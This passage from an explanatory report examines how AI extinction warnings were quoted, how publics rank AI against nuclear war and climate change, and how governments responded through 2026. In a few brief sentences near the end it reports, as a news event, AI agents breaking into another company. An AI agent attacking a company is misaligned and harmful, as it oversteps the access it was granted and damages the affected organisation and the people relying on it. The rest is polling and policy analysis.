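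HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* also shortened the quotation, leaving out Hinton's remark about climate change, "That's a huge risk too," which the South China Morning Post printed. HotHardware's readers therefore saw him decline to belittle climate change, but not why.

Bill Gates's words were also exaggerated in September 2026. He had said that AI could drive events that cause "a billion deaths". The opening sentence of Hindustan Times' *Bill Gates' big AI warning* changes this to "billions", in quotation marks, which at least doubles the death toll, although the article quotes him correctly further down.

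### How the public ranks the threats

Nobody seems to have tested whether the stronger wordings changed anyone's mind, but pollsters did measure agreement with the original statement. Elsey and Moss, researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities, polled 2,503 Americans online on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the statement's release. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

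Rethink Priorities then asked people who disagreed with the CAIS statement for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other problems mattered more. Many named climate change, although the statement doesn't mention it or rank the risks it lists. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and about 9% said that people would keep AI under control. Rethink Priorities warns that comparing AI with other threats may provoke a backlash from people who think other problems matter more.

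People who agree that AI belongs alongside nuclear war may still think nuclear war is much more likely to end humanity. In April 2023, six weeks before the statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults for the single most likely cause of human extinction. According to its post on the EA Forum, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. CAIS could cite a poll from the same spring in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The two results are compatible because people who worry about several threats could still choose only one as the most likely.

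The polling company YouGov has since asked a similar question in a way that made AI easier to choose. In August 2025, its *Artificial Intelligence* survey (2025) asked 1,128 American adults which threats they considered "the most likely to cause human extinction". They could choose up to three of eleven listed causes, name another or choose none. YouGov repeated the question six weeks later with 1,101 people in *The Rapture* (2025), a poll mostly about the end of the world in the Bible. In Britain, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) made AI harder to choose by asking respondents to name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years without a list.

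| Who answered | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults, 2024, without a list | 42% | 58% | 9% |
| Americans, August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| Democrats in the August poll | 56% | 56% | 12% |
| Republicans in the August poll | 55% | 12% | 18% |
| Americans, September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 12% |

(The British figure for nuclear war includes other weapons of mass destruction.)

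AI also ranked behind pandemics and asteroids in both American polls, and just behind a religious apocalypse in the September poll. The fall from 16% to 12% means little, because each poll has a margin of error of almost four points. After more than a decade of warnings from technology leaders, the public had not adopted their ranking or that of the superforecasters, who put AI ahead of nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

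The party figures help to explain why the two comparisons work differently. Democrats and Republicans are almost equally likely to name nuclear war, so a comparison with it means much the same to both, but they disagree widely about climate change. The Pew Research Center found a similar divide when it asked 3,605 Americans about threats to the country in March 2025. A Republican who hears that AI is more urgent than climate change may conclude only that it is more urgent than something he doesn't fear, while a Democrat may hear an attack on one of her main concerns. These figures support the EA Forum readers who thought CAIS was wise to leave climate change out.

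In the August poll, Republicans chose AI slightly more often than climate change, but YouGov interviewed only 286 Republicans, too few to be sure which they chose more often.

Rankings like these can change quickly. In January 2022, 43% of British people named nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov found that the share had risen to 61%. Both of YouGov's American polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, which could have had a similar effect on views of AI. No known poll has repeated the question since those events.

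In a newer edition of Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, two harms from AI ranked above climate change among Americans' fears: damage to the political process, in third place, and damage to the economy, in seventh. Fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships ranked just below climate change. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) begins its report on the survey with the claim that Americans are "more afraid of AI than we are of climate change", but the survey supports this only for some AI harms. None of the AI fears that Marketplace lists is about extinction.

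The exact rankings also mean little. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) points out that the survey's margin of error leaves the order from third to tenth uncertain. The result also depends heavily on which harms the researchers include. A year earlier, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) had already found that more Americans feared AI replacing workers (49.2%) than feared climate change affecting the place where they live (41.5%).

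### Worry and priorities

The polls of autumn 2026 mostly asked about AI alone, and they found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI may threaten human survival. A similar question about nuclear war might produce a similar figure, so this result doesn't show that AI now worries people more. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of extinction separately, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and 52% about climate change, and AI ranked fifth.

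People also seem to fear misuse more than loss of control. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. That is closer to Gates's view than to Hinton's, so it is hard to count the public's fear as support for leaders who rank AI first because they think nobody could control a superintelligence.

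How many people seem worried depends on how strongly the question states the danger. Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults in mid-September about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Republican and Democratic voters were equally likely to choose the most extreme answer, at 17% each, but 58% of Democratic voters supported a pause in development, compared with 44% of Republican voters.

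Polls that ask about the risks of AI in general, not only extinction, also show a partisan gap. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Those risks can include lost jobs and false information as well as the end of humanity.

Worry about extinction doesn't necessarily make AI a political priority. In early June 2026, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents this as indifference, which is too strong. A voter with only two choices may pick the cost of living and healthcare and still care about AI. But leaving AI out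 of the top two is odd for someone who expects it to cause extinction. Perhaps these voters think extinction is far away, or that nobody can prevent it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a preprint that tests messages about AI, argues that talking to people directly about the most severe risks is unlikely to build the civil society movement needed for strong AI policy. The June poll fits that argument well, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, when warnings of extinction were all over the news, complicates it. In that poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, compared with 13% who thought it would be bad (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). But people had also just read about AI agents breaking into a company, so the warnings may not explain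 the support for a slowdown. Telling a pollster that a slowdown would be good also takes much less effort than joining a campaign for one.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Gebru, Whittaker and the editors of *Nature* feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from people AI is already harming. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Everyone then said how much various dangers of AI worried them.

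Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe. It did not make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as it should have if the critics were right. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. They provide little evidence about the version that matters most for policy, because the critics were thinking largely of lawmakers, newspapers and funders. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so attention to one subject can displace another even if no individual reader cares less. The experiments also measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, and years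 of coverage may have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

No known study tests whether warnings about AI make people worry less about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi's result is mildly reassuring, but it concerns only worries about AI, both that it might kill everyone and that it causes other harms. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone has a reason to take its other harms seriously, but no similar reason to think about carbon emissions.

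One theory holds that people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. YouGov's British polls of 2022 are some evidence against it. After the invasion of Ukraine, the share of respondents who named nuclear war as a cause of extinction rose by 18 points, while the share who named climate change barely moved, from 42% to 41%. But respondents could name more than one cause, so a rise in one didn't force a fall in the other. The news from Ukraine also didn't imply that climate change was less important. A headline that calls AI a bigger threat than climate change does imply this, so it is more likely to reduce worry about climate change.

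Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether Hinton's warning, or Fortune's rewording of it, makes people less willing to pay to reduce emissions. They could show one group his full answer to Reuters, another group Fortune's version and a third an unrelated article, then ask all three how much they would pay. If only the group that read Fortune's version offered less than the third group, the cause would be the rewording rather than the warning itself.

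### Governments and the comparison in 2023

Within months of the CAIS statement, several of the world's most senior officials were repeating it. On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". His wording followed the headlines, which were stronger than the sentence the experts had signed. He also welcomed the idea, proposed by OpenAI three weeks earlier, of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

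Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union address that September and called for a body like the IPCC to assess AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. His reassurance was more faithful to the statement than much of the press coverage, since the signatories had not said the danger was near.

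These speeches are evidence that the comparison reached officials and that they found it useful, but not that it changed what governments did. Private conversations with the technology leaders may well have mattered more than the public statement they signed afterwards. Sunak announced the summit about a week after CAIS released the statement, but he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, six days before the release, and his office's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats.

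The summit's declaration is weaker than the speeches. The United States, China and more than 20 other countries agreed that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they mentioned neither extinction nor nuclear war. The summit's most durable result was the report on AI safety that Bengio chairs, which resembles the IPCC's work. In that sense, climate change may have influenced AI institutions more than nuclear weapons have, because governments have created no equivalent of the IAEA for AI.

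Some officials rejected the comparison or used it for another purpose. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tim Wu, a former White House adviser on technology, said in May 2023 that governments should deal with the harms AI was already causing, and that AI was not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. She accepted that AI might help to make biological weapons, but asked whether losing healthcare because of a faulty algorithm was not also existential for an elderly patient. Her argument is very close to Whittaker's, which suggests that critics of the comparison were influencing governments too.

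### The American response in 2026

By 2025 the American government had shifted its emphasis away from AI safety. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. When Amodei and Altman warned about AI in September 2026, President Trump dismissed their concerns as a "conspiracy", according to Hindustan Times.

Trump called AI "the next Industrial Revolution, or Internet", only larger, and said it might eventually make up a quarter of the American economy. This comparison fits his opposition to a slowdown, since a country would want to lead an industrial revolution rather than prevent it, as it would a nuclear war. He announced an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, and said the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad. KSAT's *Most Americans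 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press poll from October in which 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are ordinary tools for supervising a large company, such as a bank, and have little in common with the treaties and inspectors that limit nuclear weapons.

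The accord came 17 days after Amodei's call to slow down, but the timing alone doesn't show that his call led to it. The accord could also be explained by the attack OpenAI's agents had made on another company, most voters' support for a slowdown, or the midterm elections five weeks away. Even if the warnings did influence Trump, the comparison with nuclear war may not have, because Amodei's September essay didn't make that comparison. Companies also didn't have to believe in the comparison to sign the accord. Nvidia signed even though Huang had called comparing chips to nuclear weapons "lunacy".
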